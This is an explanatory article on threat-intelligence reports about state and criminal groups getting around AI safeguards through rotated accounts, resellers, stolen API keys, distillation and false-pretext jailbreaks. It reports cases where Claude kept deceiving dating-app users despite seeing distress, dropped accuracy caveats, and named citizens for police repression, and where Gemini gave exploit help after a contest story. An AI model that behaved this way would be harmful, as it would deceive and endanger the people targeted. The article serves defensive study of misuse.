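# Threat intelligence reports on how state and criminal groups get around AI safeguards

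## What the threat reports are and which safeguards they describe

In a threat intelligence report on AI misuse, an AI developer or security firm publicly describes people who tried to use AI models for harm and what the firm did about them. These people, whom security researchers call threat actors, include government hackers, propaganda offices, fraud gangs, spyware vendors and lone activists. Some are "state-linked", meaning that investigators tie them to a government with a stated degree of confidence. The reports mostly concern commercial models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Developers protect these models with safeguards, which are all their measures against misuse, from rules on who may open an account to the model's own refusals and the closing of accounts.

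### Who publishes the reports

The series began in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI jointly described how state-linked groups had used OpenAI's models. That May, OpenAI reported its first removals of covert influence operations, campaigns that try to sway opinion while hiding who runs them. Michigan Public (2024) reported that none of those operations relied on AI-generated material alone, and Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that AI did not solve their main problem, which was getting people to see the material.

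OpenAI went on to publish collections of cases every few months. The February collection, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), has case studies on romance scams, fake law firms and Chinese and Russian propaganda. Since June 2026 the company has also published shorter reports on one or two operations each. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts that probably came from China. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, is about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

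Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers for Google, began publishing threat reports in January 2025 and has released an update roughly every quarter since November 2025. Anthropic published its first report in March 2025 and others in August 2025, November 2025 and September 2026.

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts the cases into seven harm areas: hacking, covert propaganda, surveillance of dissidents and others, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation. Anthropic states that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Readers therefore can't use them to estimate how common any kind of misuse is or what share of attempts succeeds.

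OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian group that ran a sham research centre in Latin America and an Iranian group that placed articles under invented bylines. OpenAI said it had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

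Google's newest report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), is dated 16 November and describes attackers who hand whole stages of an intrusion to teams of AI agents. Citing that report, *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) says attackers exploited more than 20 previously unknown software flaws in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight a year earlier. The count alone does not show how many of those flaws attackers found or used with AI.

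### What a developer can see

An AI developer monitors its own service, where it can see users' requests, the model's answers, and account data such as registration phone numbers and network addresses. A social media company usually detects an influence operation once the posts are circulating, as Anthropic points out, whereas an AI developer may catch the operators while they are still choosing targets and drafting posts.

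Developers also can't see what happens to text or code after it leaves their platform, so they have to learn about it from open sources, other companies and the press. Often the main evidence that an operation succeeded is what the operators themselves say. OpenAI banned a network of accounts behind a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia. The network's messages suggested that it had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. The Russian operators in the October report claimed credit in their internal reports for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against taking their claims at face value.

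OpenAI and Anthropic both rate the reach of influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the material stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category Five, the first operation the company had disrupted at that level. Most of the influence material in Anthropic's September report drew little or no genuine engagement.

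Security firms that investigate break-ins have a different kind of evidence, such as malware, logs and other traces the intruder left behind. Google has some of both kinds because it owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations call in after an attack. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Mandiant's casework as well as on Gemini.

Evidence from victims can reveal misuse that never touches the developer's own service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used against Ukraine. The malware queried an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring, so monitoring Gemini would not have revealed it.

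Investigators on the victim's side usually lack the conversation between attacker and model. Bot Mutiny reported one exception: after attacks on South Korean banks, researchers found records of the attacker's sessions with Claude in directories the attacker had left open.

### From first signal to publication

Anthropic labels each group it catches with a GTG number, short for Generative Threat Group. In a typical case, GTG-24015, Anthropic's internal detection systems found four accounts whose users were using Claude as a news desk for Russian state media. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, and another was a contractor who wrote in Spanish for Latin American readers.

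The users had tried to hide who they were. Investigators compared Claude's output with what the outlets had published and found matches: a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, an identical post on Sputnik Africa's X account, and copy that was broadcast. Anthropic therefore assessed "with high confidence" that the users were passing the material to Russian state-owned and state-funded media. It banned the accounts, gave other companies and researchers the indicators (traces such as channel names and web addresses that help them spot the same people), and later published the case. It could not determine how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

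Some cases begin with an outside tip rather than an automated flag. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account in the Central African Republic that supplied a pro-Russian radio operation. OpenAI tipped Anthropic off about a propagandist in Kenya who had returned to OpenAI's platform after being removed. An investigation can also begin with a small part of an operation. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), investigators started with some AI-written social media posts and found a fake institute with its own website, misattributed academic papers and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia.

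The next step is linking accounts and assets. About 70 news sites that looked independent shared one hosting set-up, which let Anthropic trace them to a single Claude account and then to the operator, a French advertising agency. Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for the articles and found no evidence that a government directed them.

Attribution, or identifying who is behind an operation, relies on technical traces and the users' own carelessness. In one of OpenAI's cases, the users claimed to work for a Hong Kong company but wrote in the simplified characters used in mainland China and kept mainland office hours. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but then named their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude.

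The companies' stated confidence about who was responsible varies considerably. Anthropic has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind one campaign, but only low confidence that a person recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. OpenAI thought its Iranian case looked like work for hire but could not identify who did it.

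Outsiders cannot check most of the reports' claims because the conversations are private. The independent evidence that exists has tended to support them. The FBI had already issued a public warning about the fake law firms described in OpenAI's February report, and leaked documents that journalists published in 2023 match a surveillance product that Anthropic found under construction in 2026. Such cases support the claim that the operations were real, but they are weaker evidence of how much the model contributed, which only the developer can see.

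### The layers of safeguards

The outermost layer of safeguards controls who may use the service. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and Anthropic blocks Iran. The Russian and Iranian operators got in through VPNs, services that make a connection seem to come from another country, and the Iranians also used foreign phone numbers. A country block deters people who will not go to that trouble. It does not stop users in places where the service is legal, such as the French agency. It also does little to stop a thief with a stolen API key, a credential that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense, because the thief looks like a paying customer to the developer.

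If the access rules do not keep a user out, the model may still refuse a request, as it was trained to do. In the Central African case, the operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would target them, and Claude refused. The operator switched to anonymous sources and continued the daily broadcasts. The refusal prevented one act, possibly a very serious one, but did not stop the rest of the operation.

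A model also has to judge a request from the text it receives, because it cannot check who is writing. Much of what attackers ask for is dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Google Threat Intelligence Group described an attacker who posed as a contestant in a hacking competition, and noted that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant.

Classifiers are automated checks, separate from the model, that flag or block requests or answers in a forbidden area. Because they are separate, wording that persuades the model to comply may not get past the classifier. Google reports that it uses what it learns from each case to strengthen its classifiers and the model. Malicious requests are harder to catch when they look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places "a meaningful share of threat activity" in a grey zone of translating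 texts, modifying code or building websites. A classifier strict enough to block those requests would also block many legitimate customers.

Account monitoring can do better here because it covers a user's behaviour over days or weeks. A single tweet praising a Kenyan minister is unremarkable, but an account that requests tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous, is suspicious. However, monitoring can detect misuse only after some has happened, and a ban comes later still. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and closing a Claude account does not take down the websites. Banned users can also return. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and Anthropic expects whoever was behind it to try again.

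The last layer is restricted release, in which developers hold back their strongest models or limit the most dangerous capabilities to verified users through what they call trusted access programmes. In the cases it reported, Anthropic found only one misuse of its most capable model classes, Fable and Mythos, which was a case of illicit distillation. It says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce the model's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks.

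One Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, said its goal was to get access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, but every route failed. This is the report's best evidence that a safeguard, in this case restricted release, can hold against a capable and persistent attacker, though Anthropic can only report the misuse it noticed. Restricted release doesn't prevent misuse of models already on sale, and the cyber operations in the same report all used such models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

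### The filtering claim

Cases like these suggest the filtering claim, which is that safeguards mainly stop low-skill users, while capable and determined ones get through. This claim has three versions, and people easily shift between them.

1. Safeguards stop unskilled users.

2. Safeguards do not stop skilled users.

3. Safeguards therefore make little difference to serious harm.

Evidence that safeguards stop unskilled users would have to come largely from people who gave up after a refusal or a ban, and reports that collect notable cases seldom include them. It is also unclear what "unskilled" should mean. Anthropic argues that AI has closed much of the gap between well-resourced state operations and individuals, and gives the example of a lone French-speaking activist who got inside at least 14 of 42 political and media targets. The activist ran the campaign on stolen API keys, which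 suggests that a user may now need more skill at getting access to a model than at breaking into networks.

It seems easier to show that skilled users get past safeguards, since the reports describe many who did. But a safeguard can "stop" a user by blocking one request, slowing a project down, or ending it, and GTG-50020 did fail to reach the model it wanted most.

The conclusion about serious harm does not follow from the other two statements, even if both are true. It also requires that serious harm comes mainly from skilled users, and that these users can get around the safeguards without losing much time, scale or secrecy. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a relevant case. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. Status reports that the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit suggested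 that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI could not see whether the refusal had delayed the campaign or made it smaller or clumsier.

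## How banned users get back in: rotated accounts, resellers and stolen keys

When an AI developer catches someone misusing a model, it usually closes the account. That stops the user only if a new identity is expensive or hard to get. A new account typically requires an email address and a connection from a permitted country, and often a phone number and a payment card. Criminals sold these in bulk long before anyone wanted them for AI. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes Storm-1152, a business in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold accounts to other criminals, including the extortion gang Scattered Spider. Microsoft seized the group's infrastructure in 2023 and says that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%, which still left many fake accounts in circulation.

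Easy access to new accounts weakens account monitoring more than it weakens other safeguards. Refusals and classifiers work the same way on a new account as on an old one, but monitoring depends on an account's history. A user who switches to a new account after each warning never builds up the record that would expose them.

Users who have been banned, or who live where the developer does not offer accounts, get in by opening many accounts, by paying a reseller (an unauthorised intermediary that sells access and hides the real user), or by using stolen API keys. These methods overlap, since resellers often acquire fake accounts and stolen keys, but they differ in what they cost the user, who else pays, and what they hide from the developer.

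### Many accounts

The fake-news operation in Bangladesh, GTG-54006, took very little expertise to keep going. According to Anthropic, one person in Gaibandha District rotated through 29 Claude accounts to stay under usage limits and avoid detection. The operator's software requested batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or roughly 100 batches, an average of three to four per account.

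The operator aimed the stories at rural supporters of the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024, and wrote in internal messages that "no one knows the news is fake." Videos matching the output appeared on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but Anthropic found no sign that they spread beyond the accounts that posted them. Rotating accounts hid the total volume from anyone looking at one account, but the operator's habits, such as the fixed batches, were still detectable. Anthropic has built detections around those habits in case the operator comes back.

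Iranian propaganda institutions used even fewer accounts. GTG-34001 consisted of three, each run by someone working in or for a different state-aligned body, one of which was under the culture ministry. They needed only VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get past the block on Iran. In GTG-34007, two units that Anthropic links with high confidence to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies held 16 accounts between them. Another Iranian operator, GTG-30006, spread malware development over free accounts in 16 one-person organisations, so Anthropic paid for the computing.

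The number of accounts is a poor signal on its own, though. A group of Russian freelancers who used Claude to write software for attack drones had nine accounts, and Anthropic found that eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work.

Companies that practise illicit distillation need thousands of accounts, because they want millions of answers to train their own models on and Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the pool, the operators quickly moved their traffic to another one, and it is unknown how much the ban slowed them. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the operators were renting from a commercial service with several clients.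 Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges (a request and its answer) to Alibaba between May and July 2026.

Dividing Anthropic's counts of exchanges by its counts of accounts gives a rough idea of how visible each account was:

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | ten days | about 6 |
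| Xiaomi | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | ten days | about 280 |
| Alibaba | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million | busiest day | about 860 |

An account that sends six requests a day looks like an ordinary customer's, so Moonshot's network would be very hard to find by examining accounts one at a time. Alibaba's rate is more conspicuous, although a programmer who runs several coding agents can also send hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic says it now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation and act against the whole organisation. It also says it can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country.

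Other people bear much of the cost of maintaining large pools of accounts. The services that run these pools pay with fake or stolen cards, according to Anthropic, and also use keys that belong to legitimate companies.

Anthropic has given two sets of figures for Alibaba. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported that Anthropic told US senators in June about 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The September figures cover different dates and describe particular pools, so it would be misleading to add the two sets together or treat the difference as a trend.

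Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when the paper covered the accusation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's technology and that distillation is common in the industry. Neither point is relevant to whether the accounts were fraudulent. Tian is also not a neutral source, since Anthropic later named SenseTime in its September report as a buyer of harvested conversations.

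OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. This account from a second developer makes the general pattern more credible, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers, which depend on records only Anthropic holds.

### Resellers

A user who does not want to manage dozens of accounts can pay someone else to do it. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a professional supply of pooled accounts, relays and automated registration, which both state-linked and criminal groups use to get large amounts of anonymous access to the better paid-for models. It gives two examples, both linked to China. (UNC is Google's label for a cluster of activity that it has not yet assigned to a named group.)

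- UNC5673, which has targeted governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia, used software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single point of access. Several users can then share the cost, and the loss of one account, or even of one developer's whole service, need not interrupt the work.

- UNC6201 tried a public program that automates sign-up for premium accounts, including the checks meant to keep machines out. Google reports the attempt but gives no number of accounts obtained, so it is weak evidence of how well the program works.

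Much of this software is free and public, so a state-linked group needs no special skill to assemble such a system. Some of it has legitimate uses, such as managing a company's keys for several models. Users also exploit free trials, so the developers pay for part of the misuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group says developers can look for the network infrastructure that these relays share, which is more promising than judging accounts individually.

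Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, calls the largest networks "hydra clusters". These networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms that offer Claude, so each of those companies sees only part of the traffic.

Resellers hide their customers' identities from AI companies. Anthropic found one account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Monitoring normally involves checking whether a user's behaviour makes sense over time, which doesn't work when a dozen strangers share an account. Banning the account isn't much better, because it cuts off every customer, whatever they were doing,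 and leaves them free to buy access elsewhere. Another such service, a platform for life-science researchers, was back within days of a ban in May 2026.

An AI company may still be able to see what people ask for. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, and in that traffic Anthropic found someone, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who was analysing surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. That user believed the answers came from Moonshot's model Kimi, and so had not tried to evade Anthropic's safeguards. The platform for life-science researchers hid more because it used a service with "zero data retention", which does not store conversations for later inspection.

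Ordinary fraudsters also use resold access. GTG-15001, a Chinese app studio that bought access to Claude through Chinese resellers, built more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human matches. In two weeks of April 2026, the studio generated about 2.36 million messages, by Anthropic's count, and reached at least 25,000 people. Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts of this kind, so an AI developer can sometimes shut down a scam without first recognising it as one.

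Buying access from a reseller is risky. GTG-50021, a group that speaks Russian and Ukrainian, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its paying customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers, and the victims lost their own access to Claude.

Even a reseller that delivers the right model may keep copies of the conversations. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such records to train its models. It also says that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, uses a shell company to run a relay that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to collect the exchanges. A hacker or propaganda office that uses a reseller therefore reveals its plans to someone who may sell them. This should deter groups that care about secrecy, but there is no evidence yet that it does.

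### Stolen keys

Companies often expose their API keys by accident in public code or downloadable apps, and thieves search for them on a large scale. Anthropic reports that one affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it, searched 1.8 million Android apps for credentials of all kinds.

Once the search is running, the thief pays almost nothing for access, and the key's owner gets the bill. The owner may also come under suspicion, because the developer's records attribute the activity to them. Anthropic lists three things a thief gains: something to sell, computing at someone else's expense, and cover. A stolen key gives better cover than a fake account, which starts with no history, because it comes with the reputation of a real customer whose normal traffic can conceal the thief's.

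In several intrusions, ShinyHunters affiliates stole the victims' AI keys along with their data. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

In the spring of 2026, a lone activist tracked as GTG-50029 got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties, news media, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic says the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activist had written a program that found exposed keys, tested them and rotated through them, so that the traffic blended in with that of the rightful owners.

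The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign-management platform. Other victims lost a mailbox of 15,000 messages, lists of party donors and members, and student applications, some from minors. The activist combined this material with tens of millions of rows from older leaks, including national health identifiers, and published a search service on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

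The activist's skill is hard to judge. Writing a tool to find and rotate keys takes some competence, but the activist also used Claude to develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The attack worked on at least four sites. The activist got the keys more through other companies' carelessness than by defeating Anthropic's safeguards.

Key theft also limits how a developer can respond, because a ban would punish a paying customer whose only mistake was leaving a key exposed. Someone has to notice the theft and the owner then has to replace the key, and by then the thief may have moved on to another.

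### Buying the skill, and a model that was not for sale

Microsoft's case against a network it calls Storm-2139 shows how people in this trade divide the work. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' keys to make illicit content. That December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court, which unsealed the case in January 2025, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*.

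Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) sorts the network's members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote tools to access AI services and bypass their content filters. Providers adapted and supplied the tools, often with different levels of service and payment. Users made images with the tools, including many sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The network got into the services with keys that Microsoft's customers had exposed in public sources.

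Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) names four defendants, who the company says are in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and alleges that the network produced thousands of harmful images. Its claims against them include computer fraud, racketeering, and copyright and trademark infringement. These are Microsoft's allegations rather than court findings. Of the seven end users whom Microsoft lists without real names, three got in unlawfully but did not appear to make anything that broke its content rules. They may have wanted free or anonymous access.

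The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on. Members began to blame one another, some apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse their associates, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. These reactions are good evidence that the members were worried. Microsoft calls them evidence of a powerful deterrent, but it doesn't say how much key theft fell afterwards. It did give a figure for fraudulent sign-ups in the Storm-1152 case. The thefts that Anthropic reported in 2026 suggest that the wider trade survived. The legal route was also slow, as the lawsuit came about five months after the discovery.

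Storm-2139's users did not need its creators' skill; they only had to find a supplier. The same is true of the dating-app studio and of the laboratories that bought their way around Anthropic's block on China. When a developer reports that someone returned after a ban, that is better evidence of persistence or a budget than of sophistication. Bans stop people who give up after losing an account, and these could include skilled hackers with little interest in AI.

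GTG-50020 had attacked hotel-booking and financial companies, and after one theft of about 26 gigabytes it sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million. It then turned to the AI industry. Anthropic says that the group broke into an AI vendor's automated testing system and stole the vendor's keys for several developers' models. The group switched to those keys and continued attacking the vendor and others. It then used the same approach against about thirty AI companies, but never reached the unreleased Claude model it wanted.

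The same group gained access to models on general sale with a single break-in but could not reach the unreleased one by any route. A likely reason is that a stolen key gives a thief only what its owner is allowed to use. A thief who wants a model on sale can use any careless customer's key, but one who wants a pre-release model has to break into one of the few organisations allowed to use it. The developer can watch those organisations far more closely than it can watch the public.

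That protection depends on the organisations on the list. Anthropic reports that groups now try to reach restricted models through vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. A thief who did get an evaluator's credentials would at first look just like the evaluator. GTG-50020 is also a single case, known only from the account of the company whose model it targeted.

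## False pretexts, jailbreaks and what the models refused

A model may still refuse requests from a user who has gained access to it. Developers often publish how many accounts they ban but seldom how many requests their models refuse, so the evidence on refusals comes mostly from individual cases. In these cases, whether a model refused usually depended more on the request's apparent purpose than on how cleverly the user worded it.

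### Why a plausible story works

A model can't check who is writing, so it has to weigh the apparent purpose of a request. A hired security tester and a thief look for the same weaknesses and may ask identical questions. A developer could train the model to refuse all such questions, but the model would then be of little use to testers, students and system administrators.

A jailbreak is any wording or context that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are ready-made texts that circulate online, which people paste in along with a request. Developers can collect these texts and train their models to resist them. A false pretext is harder to train against because the user gives an ordinary reason for asking, such as coursework, a competition or a security test, and many honest users give the same reasons.

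Some requests show so little sign of their purpose that attackers don't need a pretext. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described malware that requested code from Gemini and then ran that code. Google thought the request probably wouldn't look malicious to anyone who saw it without the malware.

The dating-app studio that used Claude to pose as human matches benefited from the same problem. According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where the user had mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on. An innocent-looking set-up can apparently outweigh later warning signs.

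### From copied jailbreaks to invented experts

Google's January 2025 report covered state-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that they used Gemini for security research, coding help and influence content, but failed to find any new techniques or vulnerabilities. Attempts to get around the safeguards were less common, according to Fortune (2025). Computer Weekly reports that Google saw only a "handful" of low-effort experiments with publicly known jailbreaks, which Google said failed.

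The failed jailbreaks are weak evidence of how well Gemini would resist a serious attempt, because nobody in these cases seems to have made one. Most of the groups had little need to, since Gemini would help with research and ordinary code without a jailbreak. At least one user who copied jailbreaks from the internet belonged to a state-backed group, so crude attempts don't always come from unskilled attackers.

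By November 2025, some attackers were getting better results with false identities. One China-linked user asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the user had already broken into, and Gemini declined to give details. When the user claimed to be taking part in a security contest, Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the user appeared to learn from this and then used the same excuse for work on phishing, break-ins and tools for controlling hacked web servers.

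The Iranian state-backed group MuddyWater was researching custom malware when it, too, ran into refusals. Its members posed as a student with a final university project or as someone writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google doesn't specify how often this worked. The group also asked for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. The pretexts didn't hide these details from Google's investigators, and the details helped Google disrupt the wider campaign.

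Google responded to both cases by disabling the attackers' accounts and other assets and strengthening its classifiers and the model. Similar pretexts still appear in its next two reports. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described how APT31, a Chinese group, posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyse ways to attack specific targets in the United States. Another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. Gemini refused when the group tried to create capabilities that break Google's rules, but the group still relied on it throughout its operations.

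People who can't devise a pretext may be able to buy access to a model that someone else has jailbroken. The February report also describes an underground service that was advertised as an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a group it calls UNC2814 had told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or a specialist in analysing software. The group invented a project to match the role and used this pretext to look for flaws in devices such as routers. A malicious Android program that Google examined also gave Gemini a harmless-sounding role when requesting help to operate a victim's phone.

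In the May report, Google wrote that attackers had not yet made a breakthrough in bypassing the core security of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. This judgement comes from a passage about attacks on AI systems themselves, in which Google explains that attackers were instead tampering with the software that connects models to other programs. Models still complied with some malicious requests when these groups used an invented job, and Google's appendix lists such expert personas among the methods that attackers used to steer models past their safeguards.

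The judgement also applies only to early 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that by November more attackers were using teams of AI agents. An attacker could write a pretext into such a team's standing instructions once, instead of repeating it in every conversation.

People also use false identities for purposes other than hacking. Anthropic caught a user in China who had Claude draft a specification for a system that aims and times anti-torpedo weapons. The user claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence industry, although the specification was in Chinese and meant to win approval from a Chinese defence manufacturer. This suggests that a pretext can work even when it is inconsistent with the request.

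### What users did after a refusal

In four of the operations in its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes both what Claude refused and what the users did next.

| Operation | What the users wanted | What Claude refused | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African radio propaganda (GTG-04001) | Daily pro-Russian material, and stories naming real people as militants | Naming the people | Stories based on anonymous sources, and the daily material |
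| Recruitment of informants among Uyghurs in Syria (GTG-14010) | Profiles, recruitment messages, covert interrogation and fake personas | Covert interrogation and large-scale persona creation | Profiles, recruitment scripts and live translation |
| Malaysian election platform (GTG-84005) | Voter targeting, fake accounts and false dossiers | Several requests, in full or in part | Much of the same capability, under softer wording |
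| Chinese police-linked user (GTG-14021) | A weekly report for suppressing unrest | The report | Guidance naming ten citizens for "control" |

Anthropic does not describe the replacement stories in enough detail to show how well the Central African refusal protected people from the security forces. If the stories named no one, the danger to those people was much smaller, but an accusation from an anonymous source can still point to a particular person.

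In the same case, a milder objection from Claude did not stop the operator. The operator ran the production side of Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Wagner group founded, and used Claude to write staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep or fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator kept the weighting under a neutral label. Similarly, in a Russian state-media operation, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

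In the operation aimed at Uyghurs, Claude declined some of the most severe requests but still helped with most of the intelligence work. The operator had collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude used them to profile people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, disillusioned or separated from their families. The operator picked out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom China's security services could use as leverage.

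The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages to potential informants in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. The operation probably reached fewer people because it didn't use mass-produced personas. That matters less in recruitment than in propaganda, because a single well-placed informant can be very valuable. Anthropic does not report whether anyone agreed to inform.

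The refusals seem to have hindered the Malaysian platform very little. Anthropic links it to an Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, which sold access to it. The platform was disguised as a defensive product for countering disinformation, which may have made many of the individual requests look legitimate. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to wording that evoked a psychological operation. The user negotiated blander wording and kept building towards the same goal.

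The platform used census data and millions of voter records to target people in all 222 Malaysian constituencies through divisions over race, religion and royalty. It also managed about a thousand fake accounts, and one request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Its operators made up allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups, and Claude's own research found no support for these allegations. Anthropic saw no sign that the material spread among real communities, but it does not attribute this to the refusals.

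The Chinese police case is the clearest failure of the four. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens and sorted them by treatment, which included stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning and monitoring their movements and communications. This was arguably worse than an ordinary weekly report because it singled out individuals.

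Anthropic reports no refusals to a linked state security bureau, which used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked it for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" across these cases. In one case Claude first refused and then complied, and in another it complied over many sessions without any intervention.

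A refusal is therefore most useful when the user can't get the dangerous part of the request in another form. If rewording the request is enough to get an answer, the refusal only delays the user by a few minutes. It can even help a persistent user by revealing where the limit is, as it did for the China-linked user who found that the contest story worked on Gemini. Developers can also look for rewording after a refusal as a warning sign, although honest users rephrase too when a model refuses them by mistake.

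### Whether open malice marks an unskilled user

Anthropic argues that, in biology, open malice often suggests a user is not very sophisticated, because they are doing something dangerous in plain sight. More capable users keep an innocent explanation available. Some may not have to lie. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive science. A researcher in that position could sincerely tell a model that the work was harmless.

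If this inference held generally, it would support the filtering claim, since models refuse in response to visible malice. The fake-news operator in Bangladesh, who worked alone and openly called the output fake, fits the inference fairly well. But Claude still wrote the stories, so open malice does not reliably lead to a refusal.

Several state-linked users, however, were open about who they worked for. The Iranian propagandists who named their institutions to Claude also described their own work as "cognitive warfare". In a Chinese operation against religious groups (GTG-14020), one user disclosed being an information security officer for the state. The operation's users told Claude to take China's standpoint and to list leverage they could use against each target. The targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan.

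The operator of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to United Arab Emirates officials (GTG-84002) was just as frank. The operator's standing instructions to Claude described a coordinated operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide and named the senior officials who would receive the work. Claude worked from those instructions across hundreds of sessions. The operator also ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and had Claude write testimony for other people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council.

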